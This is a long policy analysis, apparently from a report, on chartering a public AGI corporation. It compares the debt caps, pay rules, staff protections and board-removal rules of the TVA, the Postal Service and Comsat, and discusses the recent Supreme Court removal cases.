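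For the TVA's first quarter-century, Congress paid for its dams and power plants with appropriations. In 1959 Congress required the power programme to finance itself and allowed it to sell up to $750 million of bonds. Congress raised this limit four times over the next twenty years, to $30 billion in 1979. It has not raised it again, and inflation has since cut the cap's real value by more than three-quarters. TVA (2026) reports that it receives no taxpayer funding and gets virtually all its revenue from selling electricity.

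The United States does not guarantee TVA's bonds. According to the notes to TVA's 2025 accounts, bondholders have first claim on the power revenue left after operating costs and payments in place of taxes. After paying them, TVA can use the rest only for purposes connected with its power business and for payments to the Treasury on the government's original investment.

Two requirements protect the TVA's lenders. The TVA must charge enough for power to cover its debt payments, among other costs. It must also invest in new power assets or reduce what it owes, so that it cannot let its plants wear out and spend the money elsewhere. In each five-year period, the total it puts toward these two uses must at least equal its depreciation plus the proceeds of any power facilities it sells.

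An AGI corporation could adopt the same tests, but they would protect its lenders less. Most of the TVA's customers cannot easily buy power elsewhere, so a promise to raise prices is credible. An AI lab that raised its prices might lose its customers to a competitor. The lab's assets also age much faster. Some TVA bonds mature in 2065, whereas a chip bought today may be uncompetitive in five years.

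Lenders might not examine the corporation's finances closely if they expected the government to rescue it. Fannie Mae borrowed cheaply for decades because investors assumed the government stood behind it, and in 2008 the Treasury did rescue it. Investors would probably assume the same about a corporation that held the country's most important AI models, even if the terms of its bonds ruled out a government guarantee. Congress should therefore set the debt cap as though taxpayers might have to repay the debt.

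The TVA's revenue rose from $13.7 billion to $14.2 billion in the year to September 2026, and its net income rose from $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TVA Posts 56% Net Income Gain as Fiscal 2026 Revenue Climbs 4%* (2026). Capital spending was $4.9 billion. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. TVA Board Adopts Spending Plan* reports that in August the board approved more than $13 billion for capital and maintenance projects through September 2029. The TVA's long-term plan calls for 11 to 32 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2040.

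TVA executives are now asking Congress about raising the corporation's $30 billion debt cap. Dassow (2026), in *TVA meeting with members of Congress about raising $30B debt ceiling*, reports that chief financial officer Tom Rice argues bonds would cost customers less than third-party financing because they would carry lower interest.

Maggie Shober sees no reason to rush an increase in the TVA's debt limit through the outgoing Congress, though she does not oppose every increase. In *TVA Is Cash Rich, Still Wants Congress to Raise Its Debt Limit*, written for the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, she points out that the TVA finished the year owing $24 billion, $1 billion less than it had projected. It earned more than expected because of unusual weather and also benefited from tax credits.

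She seems right that there is no emergency. In 2008 the TVA owed about $25.2 billion, and two of its former chairmen worried that new reactors would force it to ask for a higher debt cap, according to Electricity Forum's *TVA may face debt cap*. Eighteen years later it owes slightly less. But a utility that plans reactors a decade ahead also has a reason to ask for a higher cap before it reaches the current one.

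The TVA also raises money through notes issued by other companies. In October 2024, companies connected with a new power plant at Johnsonville, Tennessee, issued $800 million of notes. The TVA used most of the money to build the plant and makes lease payments that cover the notes. By September 2025, this kind of debt totaled $1.7 billion. Because other companies issue the notes, the debt does not appear to count toward the TVA's bond cap. The TVA also treats the lease payments as operating costs, so they are paid before the bondholders.

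For an AGI corporation this gap could be very large, because AI companies already rent much of their computing power. If the cap covered only bonds, the corporation could sign a ten-year lease on a $50 billion data centre and report no borrowing. The charter should count long leases and guaranteed purchases as debt.

### The Postal Service's losses

The Postal Service's total debt is capped at $15 billion, a limit unchanged since fiscal 1992, and can grow by no more than $3 billion in any one year, as PolicyRisk's *§2005 Obligations*, a statutory summary updated in April 2026, explains. The yearly limit covers borrowing for both capital projects and operating costs.

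The Postal Service is a much bigger business than the TVA, with reported operating revenue of $80.5 billion for fiscal 2025 (U.S. Postal Service, 2025). It lost $9.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $9 billion in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Postal Primer*. *USPS warns of major changes to post offices and mail delivery* (Sanders, 2026) reports a loss of $6.5 billion for fiscal 2026.

Much of the Postal Service's trouble comes from having to serve everyone while people send less mail. Postmaster General David Steiner told the Senate in June 2026 that annual volume had fallen from 213 billion pieces in 2006 to 109 billion (Steiner 2026, *Reforming the U.S. Postal Service's Broken Business Model*). The law still requires delivery six days a week to more than 170 million addresses. Steiner said that 84 percent of city routes, 52 percent of rural routes and about 18,000 post offices lose money.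 The service's regulator also limits how often it may raise prices.

Steiner was arguing for more help from Congress, so he had reason to stress costs outside his control. Members of Congress have also blamed management. But the basic difficulty would arise in any corporation that had to offer an unprofitable service and fund it from sales. If Congress wanted an AGI corporation to give every school free access, it should appropriate money for that duty and let the duty lapse in any year it did not provide the money. Newhouse (2026), in *USPS financial crisis won't be solved until Congress defines its service mission*, reports that the postal regulator similarly told lawmakers they had to decide what mail service they wanted before the finances could work.

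The Postal Service has kept running up obligations despite its borrowing limit. Steiner testified that it had reached the $15 billion limit years earlier. It has also missed nearly $31 billion in payments, about twice what the law lets it borrow, largely for its employees' retirement benefits. Steiner acknowledged that the service was in effect borrowing from its employees' retirement funds.

These missed payments have delayed the Postal Service's cash crisis. In March, OPB's *The Postal Service may be out of cash in 2027* (2026) reported that the service could not borrow more and might soon be unable to pay staff and suppliers. By June the service had paused some retirement contributions, and NPR's *Postal Service says its cash crisis is delayed until at least 2031* (2026) reported that it would likely run out of cash between 2031 and 2034. The service held $8.9 billion in unrestricted cash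 at the end of May. Steiner said it would run out by the end of September if it met all its obligations on time.

Heckman (2026), in *USPS 'got the job done' delivering ballots*, reports that in November the Postal Service was still seeking substantially more funding from the incoming Congress, which Democrats will control. It has also asked for a borrowing limit of $34.5 billion. Steiner argues that inflation and revenue growth since the early 1990s would justify a limit of $30 billion to $40 billion. If Congress raised the total limit to $34.5 billion but kept the $3 billion yearly limit, the service would need six and a half years to borrow the extra $19.5 billion.

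An AGI corporation that hit its debt limit might similarly delay payments to chip suppliers, promise its researchers large bonuses later, or put off security work whose absence outsiders wouldn't notice. The charter could require it to report overdue bills and deferred pay alongside its debt, and to count them against the limit once they passed a modest threshold.

### Comsat's share sale

Comsat raised its money from investors before it had a product. In June 1964 it sold 10 million shares at $20 each, for $200 million in total, and it launched its first satellite, Early Bird, the following April. Congress had instructed Comsat to seek the widest possible distribution of its shares among Americans. AT&T alone bought about 29 percent of the company, more than half the shares reserved for carriers.

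Selling shares suited Comsat because nobody knew which kind of satellite would work best or how quickly customers would come, and shareholders have no right to repayment on a fixed date. Bonds would have committed the company to interest payments before it had sold any telephone circuits. An AGI project has the same problem to a greater degree, but a wholly owned corporation cannot sell shares to the public.

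Congress could fill the gap by appropriating a large sum at the start and treating it as the government's investment, as it effectively did for the TVA. If the charter only let an AGI corporation borrow up to a cap, the corporation would have to build its business from nothing on borrowed money. Neither the TVA nor the Postal Service had to do that. The TVA had dams paid for by appropriations, and the Postal Service inherited a national network from the old department.

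The starting sum would have to be much larger than Comsat's. In today's money, $200 million in 1964 is a little over $2 billion.

### How much AI companies spend

CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, has revenue similar to the TVA's. It took in $3.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $14.6 billion at an annual rate, according to EconoTimes. But it forecast up to $39 billion in capital spending for the year, nearly eight times what the TVA spent. At $39 billion a year, it would spend the equivalent of Comsat's entire share sale, adjusted for inflation, in about three weeks.

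The largest technology companies spend several times more. In February 2026 Amazon told investors it expected about $200 billion of capital spending that year, and Google's parent, Alphabet, expected $175 billion to $185 billion. Not all of that is for AI. Both companies can pay for much of it out of profits from other businesses, which a new public corporation would not have.

Labs' sales have grown quickly too. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. That was more than the TVA earns, but much less than the cost of the computing OpenAI had promised to buy.

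The Congressional Research Service puts AI-related investment in the United States this year at close to $600 billion, about twenty times the TVA's $30 billion borrowing cap.

### An invented example

Suppose an AGI corporation spends $40 billion a year on computing and can pay $10 billion of that from its own cash. These figures are invented, though the first is close to CoreWeave's forecast. The corporation would have to borrow the other $30 billion, or $2.5 billion a month.

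Under the TVA's cap, the corporation would use up its borrowing authority in twelve months. Under the Postal Service's yearly limit, it could borrow $3 billion, a tenth of the gap. That would leave it with $13 billion for computing, about a third of what it had planned to spend. Even the $34.5 billion total that the Postal Service wants, without a yearly limit, would last less than fourteen months.

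In the second year, the corporation could spend only $8.5 billion on computing, about a fifth of the previous year's amount. This assumes 5 percent interest, roughly what the TVA paid on its ten-year bonds in 2025, and repayment over five years, because the chips will not be worth much after that. The corporation would owe $1.5 billion in interest and $6 billion in principal, leaving $2.5 billion of its $10 billion in cash. Repaying the principal would let it borrow another $6 billion under the cap.

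If Congress instead kept raising the cap and the corporation's own cash stayed at $10 billion, the debt would reach about $166 billion after five years, and interest would take more than $8 billion of that cash. Borrowing can carry the project through a few years of losses, but only if revenue is growing fast enough to replace the loans, which is Truman's test of whether a programme could support itself.

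Any debt cap close to those of the TVA or the Postal Service would bring a large AI project back to Congress within about a year. The example leaves out many details, such as that computing may get cheaper and that the corporation might rent chips when demand is low instead of buying them, but such details would not change the result much.

### The cap as a check and as a lever

A debt cap is useful partly because it makes the corporation return to Congress when it needs to borrow more. The corporation then has to explain how it used the money it borrowed under the last cap, and Congress can refuse an increase by doing nothing. This puts Congress in a much stronger position than if it had to pass a law to stop a project already under way. Congress could also attach conditions to each increase, such as a clean audit or a successful outside test of the model's security.

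The Postal Service's request shows how this works. On November 4 the Congressional Postal Service Caucus (2026) sent Steiner a letter, signed by thirteen members from both parties, asking how he would spend the extra $19.5 billion and how long it would last. They also asked how much the service had actually saved by changing its transport routes. It had once expected to save about $650 million a year, but its inspector general later found no long-term savings targets for the plan. These are good questions, and the service might have ignored them if it had not needed the money.

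The members also pressed for better service in their own districts. They asked whether a higher limit would lead the Postal Service to reverse its 2024 decision to loosen delivery targets, and how much of the money would improve on-time delivery. Those are reasonable concerns for elected representatives, but with an AGI corporation the equivalent might be a demand for a data centre in a powerful senator's state, or for the model to answer questions about abortion or immigration differently. A member could get such a change without legislating it, by delaying an increase in the debt limit until the corporation agreed.

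A government corporation can also put pressure on Congress. Steiner has warned of drastic changes in the number of post offices if Congress does not act. An AGI corporation could warn that without more money it would cut off hospitals that relied on its models, or that China would pull ahead. Congress might then approve the increase without much scrutiny, particularly if it had only a few weeks to decide.

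A debt cap that the corporation reaches every year would more or less recreate annual appropriations, with a crisis in place of the usual timetable, while one that lasts a decade would hardly limit it at all. A cap of about three years' planned borrowing seems a sensible compromise, with a vote on raising it scheduled at least a year before the money is due to run out. A yearly limit within the total would stop the corporation from borrowing it all at once, but that limit should be a share of the total and not a fixed sum like the Postal Service's $3 billion.

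The charter should also set a rule for when Congress does not vote in time. The corporation could keep serving its customers and paying its lenders and staff, but it could not start training a larger model, the most dangerous part of the project, until Congress approved it. This would remove much of the corporation's power to threaten Congress with a collapse. Neither the TVA nor the Postal Service has such a rule.

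### When revenue outgrows the cap

A borrowing cap restrains a corporation only if it needs to borrow. Suppose the hypothetical corporation's technology succeeds and the cash it generates rises from $10 billion to $60 billion a year. It could then pay for all its computing, retire its debt and still have money to expand, without ever having to ask Congress for anything.

Congress would then have to pass a law to regain control, and the President could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if the President supported the corporation, only a little over a third of one chamber would be needed to block the law. Congress seldom uses its existing power to restrict corporations' spending, and it would be less likely to use it against a corporation that was popular, profitable and essential to many voters' jobs.

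Bostrom expects competition to reduce profits, so revenue on this scale may never come. But the charter has to be written before anyone knows whether it will, and the corporation's founders would be hoping for the success that would make it independent of Congress.

One remedy is to put an end date on the corporation's permission to spend its receipts. If that permission expired every five years unless Congress voted to renew it, inaction would again favour Congress, because even a rich corporation would lose the permission without a vote. Lenders would worry about bonds that matured after the expiry date, so the charter would have to let debt payments continue even if the permission lapsed.

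A second remedy is to require the corporation to send cash above a fixed reserve to the Treasury, much as the Federal Reserve hands over its profits. This would stop it from building a fund that could pay for years of work without approval. But it would give the Treasury a reason to want higher sales, which could pull the corporation away from its public purpose. Managers could also avoid the payment by spending the surplus first, most obviously on more chips.

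For that reason the charter probably also needs a ceiling on spending for new models, whatever the source of the money. The unit for that ceiling is hard to choose. The price of computing tends to fall, so a ceiling in dollars would permit a larger training run each year without a vote. A ceiling on the computing used in a single run would be more stable, though better methods can get more capability from the same amount, and Congress would have to revisit the number every few years.

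## Hiring and paying staff outside the civil service

Even a very well-paid research staff would cost an AGI corporation far less than its computing. If 1,000 researchers earned an average of $2 million a year, they would cost $2 billion, a twentieth of the $40 billion that the hypothetical corporation spent on computing. But ordinary federal rules would limit most of them to about $200,000 a year.

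### Ordinary federal rules

Most federal professionals are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades. Their pay cannot exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the scale for senior political appointees. That limit is $197,200 in 2026. Senior executives and senior scientists can earn up to $228,000. Agencies can seek permission to pay more for a few critical posts, normally up to a Cabinet secretary's salary of $253,100.

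Hiring is also slow. An agency normally has to advertise a job, assess applicants, give preference to qualified veterans and choose from the resulting list. This process has taken about 100 days on average in recent years. The government's personnel office can let agencies skip most of these steps when candidates are scarce, and has done so for some AI jobs, so speed is easier to fix than pay. Tech Force, a programme launched in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into government, offered roughly $150,000 to $200,000.

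Conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on matters that would affect their own finances. A researcher who arrived with $5 million of OpenAI shares would probably have to sell them or get a waiver before helping to build a competing model. A second criminal law bars anyone else from paying federal employees for their government work, so a philanthropist could not supplement the researcher's salary. These laws apply to TVA staff too. They should also apply to an AGI corporation's staff, because the corporation might buy chips or license models from companies in which its staff held shares.

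Security clearances are harder to work around. In 2024 and 2025, a new top-secret clearance typically took around eight months, and non-citizens can get only limited access to classified information. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. Many have since become citizens, but a lab that required a clearance for every job would still exclude a large part of the field. The charter could require clearances only for classified work and for access to the model weights. It should also expressly allow the corporation to hire non-citizens, since annual spending laws bar federal agencies from paying many of them.

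### What AI labs pay

Salary is often the smaller part of a researcher's pay at a leading lab. Visa filings compiled by Business Insider in 2025 showed average base salaries of about $290,000 for technical staff at OpenAI and nearly $390,000 at Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards that year averaged about $1.5 million per employee, across a staff of about 4,000.

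A few people get far more. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years after he turned down half that. The offer works out to roughly 250 times a Cabinet secretary's salary each year. A public lab could hire good researchers without matching such offers, and some people would accept less to work for the public or to use a very large computing cluster. But OpenAI's average pay is a better guide to the market than Deitke's offer, and it is still several times what federal rules allow.

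### The rules at the TVA, the Postal Service and Comsat

An AGI corporation would need an exemption from these rules in its charter. The TVA's exemption is broad. The *Tennessee Valley Authority Act of 1933* (govinfo's official text) lets the chief executive appoint staff with the board's consent and without regard to the civil service laws. The act sets no ceiling on pay, and the board bases its pay plan on an annual survey of similar jobs in private industry, publicly owned utilities and government.

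The TVA has had its hiring exemption since 1933, but its freedom over pay is newer. Until Congress changed the rules in 2004, the TVA could not pay any regular employee a higher salary than its directors received. In 1986 it got around this limit by contracting with an engineering firm for a retired admiral, Steven White, to run its troubled nuclear programme at about $355,000 a year. An AGI corporation with a low pay ceiling would probably contract out its most important research in the same way. It would then have the dependence on contractors that Sitaraman and Pascal wanted public hiring to prevent.

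The TVA's board must approve every salary above level IV of the Executive Schedule. At an AI lab, that rule could cover nearly every researcher, so an AGI charter should instead let the board approve pay bands and review individual salaries only for the highest-paid staff.

The TVA's chief executive has been among the best-paid federal employees. According to the TVA's annual report for fiscal 2025, Jeff Lyash received $10.5 million in 2024, including a $2.4 million rise in the value of his pension. His successor, Don Moul, received $5.7 million in 2025. But these sums are modest for the industry. The TVA compares itself mainly with investor-owned utilities, and Moul's target pay was below the 25th percentile of its sample.

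The law requires the Postal Service to pay its staff comparably to the private sector but caps salaries at a Cabinet secretary's level. Bonuses can raise an executive's total pay to the Vice President's official salary, or to 120 percent of it (about $350,000) for up to 12 people in critical posts. The Postal Service's revenue is more than five times the TVA's, so its executives earn very little for the size of the business. Under a similar cap, an AGI corporation could not pay even its chief executive as much as an average Anthropic researcher's base salary.

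Unions negotiate pay for about 90% of the Postal Service's career employees. Postal workers cannot strike, but if talks fail, an arbitration panel sets binding terms. An AGI corporation could also allow collective bargaining, though a standard pay scale would make it harder to compete for a few unusually valuable researchers.

Comsat had no such limits. The 1962 act let the board set officers' pay, but barred officers from drawing a salary from anyone else while they worked there. Comsat was a private company and could pay its employees partly in shares. The FCC controlled later share issues, so it would have had some say over a large share plan.

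### Substitutes for shares

A wholly owned corporation has no shares to give its staff, so the TVA pays everyone in cash. Its retention awards for senior staff work like restricted stock. They pay a fixed sum in three yearly instalments, and people who leave early generally lose what remains. The TVA also gives recruits cash to replace awards they forfeited when they left their previous employers. An AGI corporation would need to offer both kinds of payment.

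Unlike equity, a fixed award such as a retention award does not offer the chance of a very large gain. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later, so a $1 million stake in the company would have grown to about $3 million, ignoring dilution.

The charter could allow "phantom shares", which pay cash in proportion to an outside appraiser's estimate of the corporation's value. The corporation would owe the most when it was doing well and could more easily afford to pay, but staff would also have a strong incentive to release profitable models quickly. Capping the gain, perhaps at three times the original award, would weaken that incentive but make recruitment somewhat harder. The corporation should report the amounts it owes along with its other deferred pay.

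Performance awards could reward safety as well as sales, but the TVA's awards show that good results on some measures can make up for failure on another. Its awards for 2023 to 2025 gave 45 percent of the weight to the cost of power, 30 percent to avoiding power cuts, 15 percent to the nuclear fleet and 10 percent to a survey of customers and others. The nuclear fleet scored far below the minimum and earned nothing, yet executives still received 98 percent of their target, largely because the measure for power cuts paid double. An AGI corporation that treated safety as one weighted measure among several could likewise pay full bonuses after a serious safety failure. It would be better to pay no performance awards in a year when the lab failed its safety requirements.

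### The TVA disputes of 2020 and 2026

The TVA's freedom to choose its staff and set their pay drew President Trump's attention in 2020. The TVA was replacing in-house technology workers with contractors that he said relied heavily on foreign workers with H-1B visas, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Tennessee Valley Authority board members over outsourcing controversy* reports that U.S. Tech Workers, a non-profit that wants to limit those visas, had criticised the TVA for laying off at least 64 Americans.

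On August 3, at a White House meeting with the group, Trump removed the TVA's chairman, Skip Thompson, and another director, Richard Howorth. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that he threatened to remove more directors if the TVA kept hiring foreign labour. He also told the board to replace Lyash with someone who earned no more than $500,000. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, noted that only the board, not the President, could dismiss Lyash.

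The TVA gave way on outsourcing within days. Lyash met the White House chief of staff and counsel, and that Thursday the TVA abandoned the layoffs. "We were wrong in not fully understanding the impact on our employees," he said in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Tennessee Valley Authority bends to Trump*. The TVA did not give way on pay. According to Fortune (2025), it maintained that its chief executive's pay was in the bottom quartile for the power industry. Lyash stayed until 2025.

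Trump tried again in March 2026. By then, his appointees held a majority on the board because of the removals of 2025 (Camacho, *Trump asks TVA to cut CEO's salary by over 90%*, 2026). The White House's *Promoting Fiscal Responsibility in Compensation Practices at the Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026) gave the board 90 days to consider a $500,000 limit on every employee's total pay, including bonuses. The memorandum compared TVA executives with the President, who earns $400,000, and the highest-paid state governor, who earns about $254,000. The TVA's act bases pay on a survey, so the limit was to apply only if it was consistent with the survey. But the White House also told the board to give government salaries more weight in that survey.

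About three weeks later, Moul gave notice that he would resign. The proposed cut could limit the pool of possible successors, according to *Why this TVA chief exec could be more challenging to replace* (Camacho, 2026). Energy Central reported that by the end of May the TVA had cut 15 executive posts and frozen executive pay, but that it seemed reluctant to adopt a specific cap and planned to keep using market medians.

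The new chief executive, Mike Skaggs, receives a $500,000 salary and can earn another $499,000 for performance. This is the lowest package since Congress created the post, though it could reach twice the limit in the memorandum. In November the board kept the package unchanged for another year despite record revenue (Dassow, 2026, *TVA CEO pay lowest it's ever been as revenue tops $14B*). Two days later Skaggs accepted the job permanently (Dassow, 2026, *Mike Skaggs takes permanent TVA CEO role. Tom Rice selected president*).

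The TVA did find a chief executive, Skaggs, for less than a tenth of what Lyash made in 2024, but he was a former TVA executive, and his case is weak evidence of whether a young researcher would turn down Meta for $500,000. An AGI corporation would also be more exposed to both complaints, since it would need many foreign researchers and might pay hundreds of people more than the President earns. Its charter should name AI developers as the main comparison in the pay survey and specify how much weight they get. It should also protect pay the corporation has already promised from later cuts. Neither rule would help much if the President could replace the board with people willing to set pay as low as the law allowed.

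### Protections for staff

Employees outside the civil service can have much less protection against dismissal. Before firing an ordinary career employee who has completed the trial period, an agency must usually give 30 days' notice and written reasons. The employee can reply and then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal body that hears such cases. At the TVA, only veterans and certain others with hiring preference have that right of appeal, although union contracts give many other workers a grievance procedure.

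An AI lab needs to be able to end projects and dismiss weak researchers quickly. The full civil service process would probably be too slow, but the charter could still require written reasons, a short period to respond and severance pay. The charter should also require an independent review before dismissing staff who test models for danger or guard the weights, because managers may be tempted to fire people who delay a release.

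The main federal whistleblower law covers corporations listed in the Government Corporation Control Act, so it protects TVA staff. The Postal Service is not on the list, and the courts have held that its employees cannot use this law, so they rely largely on the service's own rules. To protect an AGI corporation's staff, Congress should add the corporation to the list or extend the law to it by name.

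Even then, the law might not cover the most important warnings about AI. It protects employees who disclose lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A researcher who believed the next model might deceive its operators could struggle to show the danger was specific. The charter should protect staff who report dangerous capabilities, weak security or misleading test results in good faith to the inspector general, Congress or authorised outside evaluators.

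Employees also need somewhere to take a complaint if the usual bodies stop working. Federal whistleblowers normally go first to the Office of Special Counsel and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In 2025 President Trump removed the Special Counsel and a board member, and the board lacked a quorum for about half the year. A right to sue in federal court after a fixed delay would give the corporation's staff another route.

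Security clearances create another gap, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the Merit Systems Protection Board cannot review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. A manager who could not fire a whistleblower might have the person's clearance revoked instead. The charter could require the corporation to keep paying such an employee, and to offer unclassified work where possible, while an official outside the corporation investigates whether the revocation was retaliation.

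Retention awards and phantom shares could also discourage staff from speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to cancel departing employees' vested shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. An AGI corporation should have no power to punish a lawful disclosure by cancelling pay that staff have already earned. If it wrongly dismisses a whistleblower, it should pay the awards that person would have received by staying.

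The charter should also copy the TVA's 1933 ban on political tests in hiring and promotion. The ban requires the TVA to choose staff on merit and the President to remove any director who breaks it. A president who wants loyal staff would have little reason to enforce the ban, so the charter should let employees and rejected applicants sue to enforce the AGI corporation's version.

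## Designing a board that can survive presidential removals

The charter's rules on borrowing, pay and staff would do little good if the President could freely replace the directors who apply them. He can do so at the TVA, because its act gives directors fixed terms but does not require the President to have a reason for dismissing one early. Franklin Roosevelt fired its chairman, Arthur Morgan, in 1938, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal.

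### The TVA's lost quorum

In early 2025 the TVA had six directors for its nine seats, one more than its quorum of five. President Trump fired Michelle Moore on March 27 and the chairman, Joe Ritch, on April 1, which left four. He fired a third director, Beth Geer, on June 10. The administration had given no public explanation by October, according to Hill Heat's *Nominations of Mitch Graves, Jeff Hagood, Randall Jones, and Arthur Graham* (2025).

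Trump may have fired TVA directors partly over the choice of chief executive. In March, Tennessee's senators, Marsha Blackburn and Bill Hagerty, complained that the TVA was too slow to develop small nuclear reactors and urged Trump to appoint an interim chief executive. Only the board can make that appointment. Camacho (2025), in *Trump kneecaps TVA board ahead of major policy decisions*, notes that Trump instead fired directors, which was legal, and that he dismissed Ritch days after the board announced its own choice for the job.

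The TVA kept generating electricity without a quorum. Its bylaws let it continue routine operations and programmes the board had already approved, but not launch new initiatives, change strategy or make significant policy decisions. For example, *White House nominates four to TVA board* (Camacho, 2025) reported that in May 2025 the board could not pass its long-term plan for new power plants. It adopted one in August 2026. The firings explain only part of that delay, since *Years in the making, TVA's long-term energy plan misses the mark* (Barnes, 2026), written for the environmental group Appalachian Voices, describes years of delays and several drafts. The TVA was still able to apply for a permit to build a small reactor in May 2025, while it had no quorum.

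A utility can run for a while on an old plan because demand for power changes fairly slowly. An AI lab running on an old plan might miss a whole generation of models. It might also keep training a model that the old board approved, with no board able to stop the training if the model turned out to be dangerous.

The TVA regained its quorum in January 2026, about nine months after losing it, when directors whom the Senate had confirmed in December took their seats. But it may soon lose it again. WIVK-FM's *TVA Board Faces Potential Quorum Crisis as Two Members Near Departure* (2026) reports that the terms of two of the six current directors, Arthur Graham and Bobby Klein, ended in May. The law lets them stay until January 3, 2027, after which only four directors would remain, too few for a quorum. This time the cause would be expired terms and slow confirmations, without the President firing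 anyone.

On December 3 Trump nominated four more people, including Nelwyn Inman, a Chattanooga lawyer, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press's *Chattanooga lawyer nominated to TVA board* (2026). Inman was nominated for the rest of a term ending in May and for a further term to 2032, according to the White House's *Nominations Sent to the Senate* (2026). Trump had already nominated Graham for another term and Lee Beaman for Klein's seat. If the Senate confirmed even one of the six by January 3, the board would keep its quorum. Nominations lapse when a Congress ends, so Trump would have to resubmit any the Senate had not confirmed.

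The board made several large decisions while it still could. In November it approved a power supply for the metals company Korea Zinc and an application concerning the Watts Bar nuclear plant (Dassow, 2026, *TVA board approves Korea Zinc power, Watts Bar application. See all votes*). The same week, it split the jobs of president and chief executive, with the president to run daily operations (Everett, 2026, *Browns Ferry veteran Mike Skaggs named permanent CEO of TVA*).

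### The Postal Service's governors

By law, the President can remove postal governors only for cause, a protection that TVA directors lack. The governors serve seven-year terms, and no more than five of the nine may belong to the same party. They choose the Postmaster General and can dismiss him.

These rules mattered in 2021, when many Democrats wanted President Biden to get rid of the Postmaster General, Louis DeJoy. Some urged Biden to fire the governors who supported DeJoy, but he filled vacant seats instead. Biden's appointees held a majority by 2022, yet DeJoy stayed until March 2025. Anyone who thinks a President should be able to change how the mail runs will see this as a defect, but it would be reassuring at an AGI lab with competent leaders.

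But for-cause protection does not fill empty seats. The postal board lost its quorum in December 2014 because governors' terms ran out and the Senate did not confirm replacements. Senator Bernie Sanders blocked a group of President Obama's nominees after postal unions objected to two of them. By the end of 2016 there were no governors left, and the quorum did not return until August 2019. Mail delivery continued because the board had delegated many of its powers to an emergency committee before losing its quorum. Still, the gap lasted more than four and a half years, about six times as long as the one Trump's firings caused at the TVA.

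### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) makes copying the postal model risky. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection laws. The FTC's statute let the President remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

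On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that protecting FTC commissioners from removal without cause violates the separation of powers. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, who cannot be responsible for how officers use that power unless he can remove them. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which Congress had relied on for ninety years when it created independent agencies.

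Roberts pointed to the FTC's powers to make rules with the force of law, decide cases in-house, and sue companies in federal court on behalf of the United States. Under his more general test, an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. The leaders of an agency that exercises no executive power at all may still be protected from removal. The Court remarked that not every office Congress creates comes with such power, and cited the Boy Scouts, a society of florists and Georgetown University as examples of congressionally chartered bodies.

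The Court's footnote about remedies matters nearly as much to someone drafting a charter as the holding does. It observed that in earlier cases the Court had struck out the invalid removal protection and left the rest of the statute in place. Congress might therefore give an AGI corporation sweeping powers because it trusted an independent board, and the corporation could keep those powers after the board lost its independence.

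Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, questioned whether Congress would have delegated so much power to independent agencies if it had known that presidents would come to control them. Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take those powers back, although a simple majority may have been enough to grant them.

The majority's argument about accountability has some merit. If an AGI project went badly wrong, voters could punish a President who controlled it but could do little to a board of experts with long terms. Roberts also argued that agencies insulated from the President often become more subservient to Congress, and the Postal Service's dealings with its congressional caucus offer some support for this. But presidential elections happen only every four years, so they are a slow check on a President who controls the most capable AI in the country.

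### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold for-cause protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. The Court let her stay in office while her case continued because Trump had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond.

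Roberts relied on the history of the first two national banks. The First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791, with directors who answered only to private shareholders. At the Second Bank, chartered in 1816, private shareholders chose 20 of the 25 directors and the President chose the other five. Roberts drew from this history the principle that monetary policy should be free of political interference, and he found that the Federal Reserve follows it under modern conditions. He added that the ruling does not mean Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

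An essay in Just Security calls this history faulty, and Just Security's *Lost to History* (2026) criticises how the Court used the past in both cases. Justice Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. The government had not challenged the governors' protection from removal, so the Court upheld it without hearing the full argument it normally would.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far and suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precedents when it considers others. A precedent for an AGI corporation would be hard to find. The early government made its own coins and muskets, but the President controlled the Mint and the armouries. The First and Second Banks of the United States are a better precedent for a company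 with mostly private directors than for a wholly owned lab.

If a court upheld for-cause protection for an AGI corporation, the charter's wording would still matter. In *Cook*, the Court said only that "cause" sets a substantial threshold at the Federal Reserve and left its exact meaning open. A charter should list the permitted reasons for removal and require written charges, time to reply and a quick court hearing. It should also say whether the director stays in office during this process. Cook kept her seat while her case was heard, but the Court let Slaughter's removal take effect during her lawsuit, and she waited fifteen months after her dismissal for a final decision.

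### Whether selling AI is an executive power

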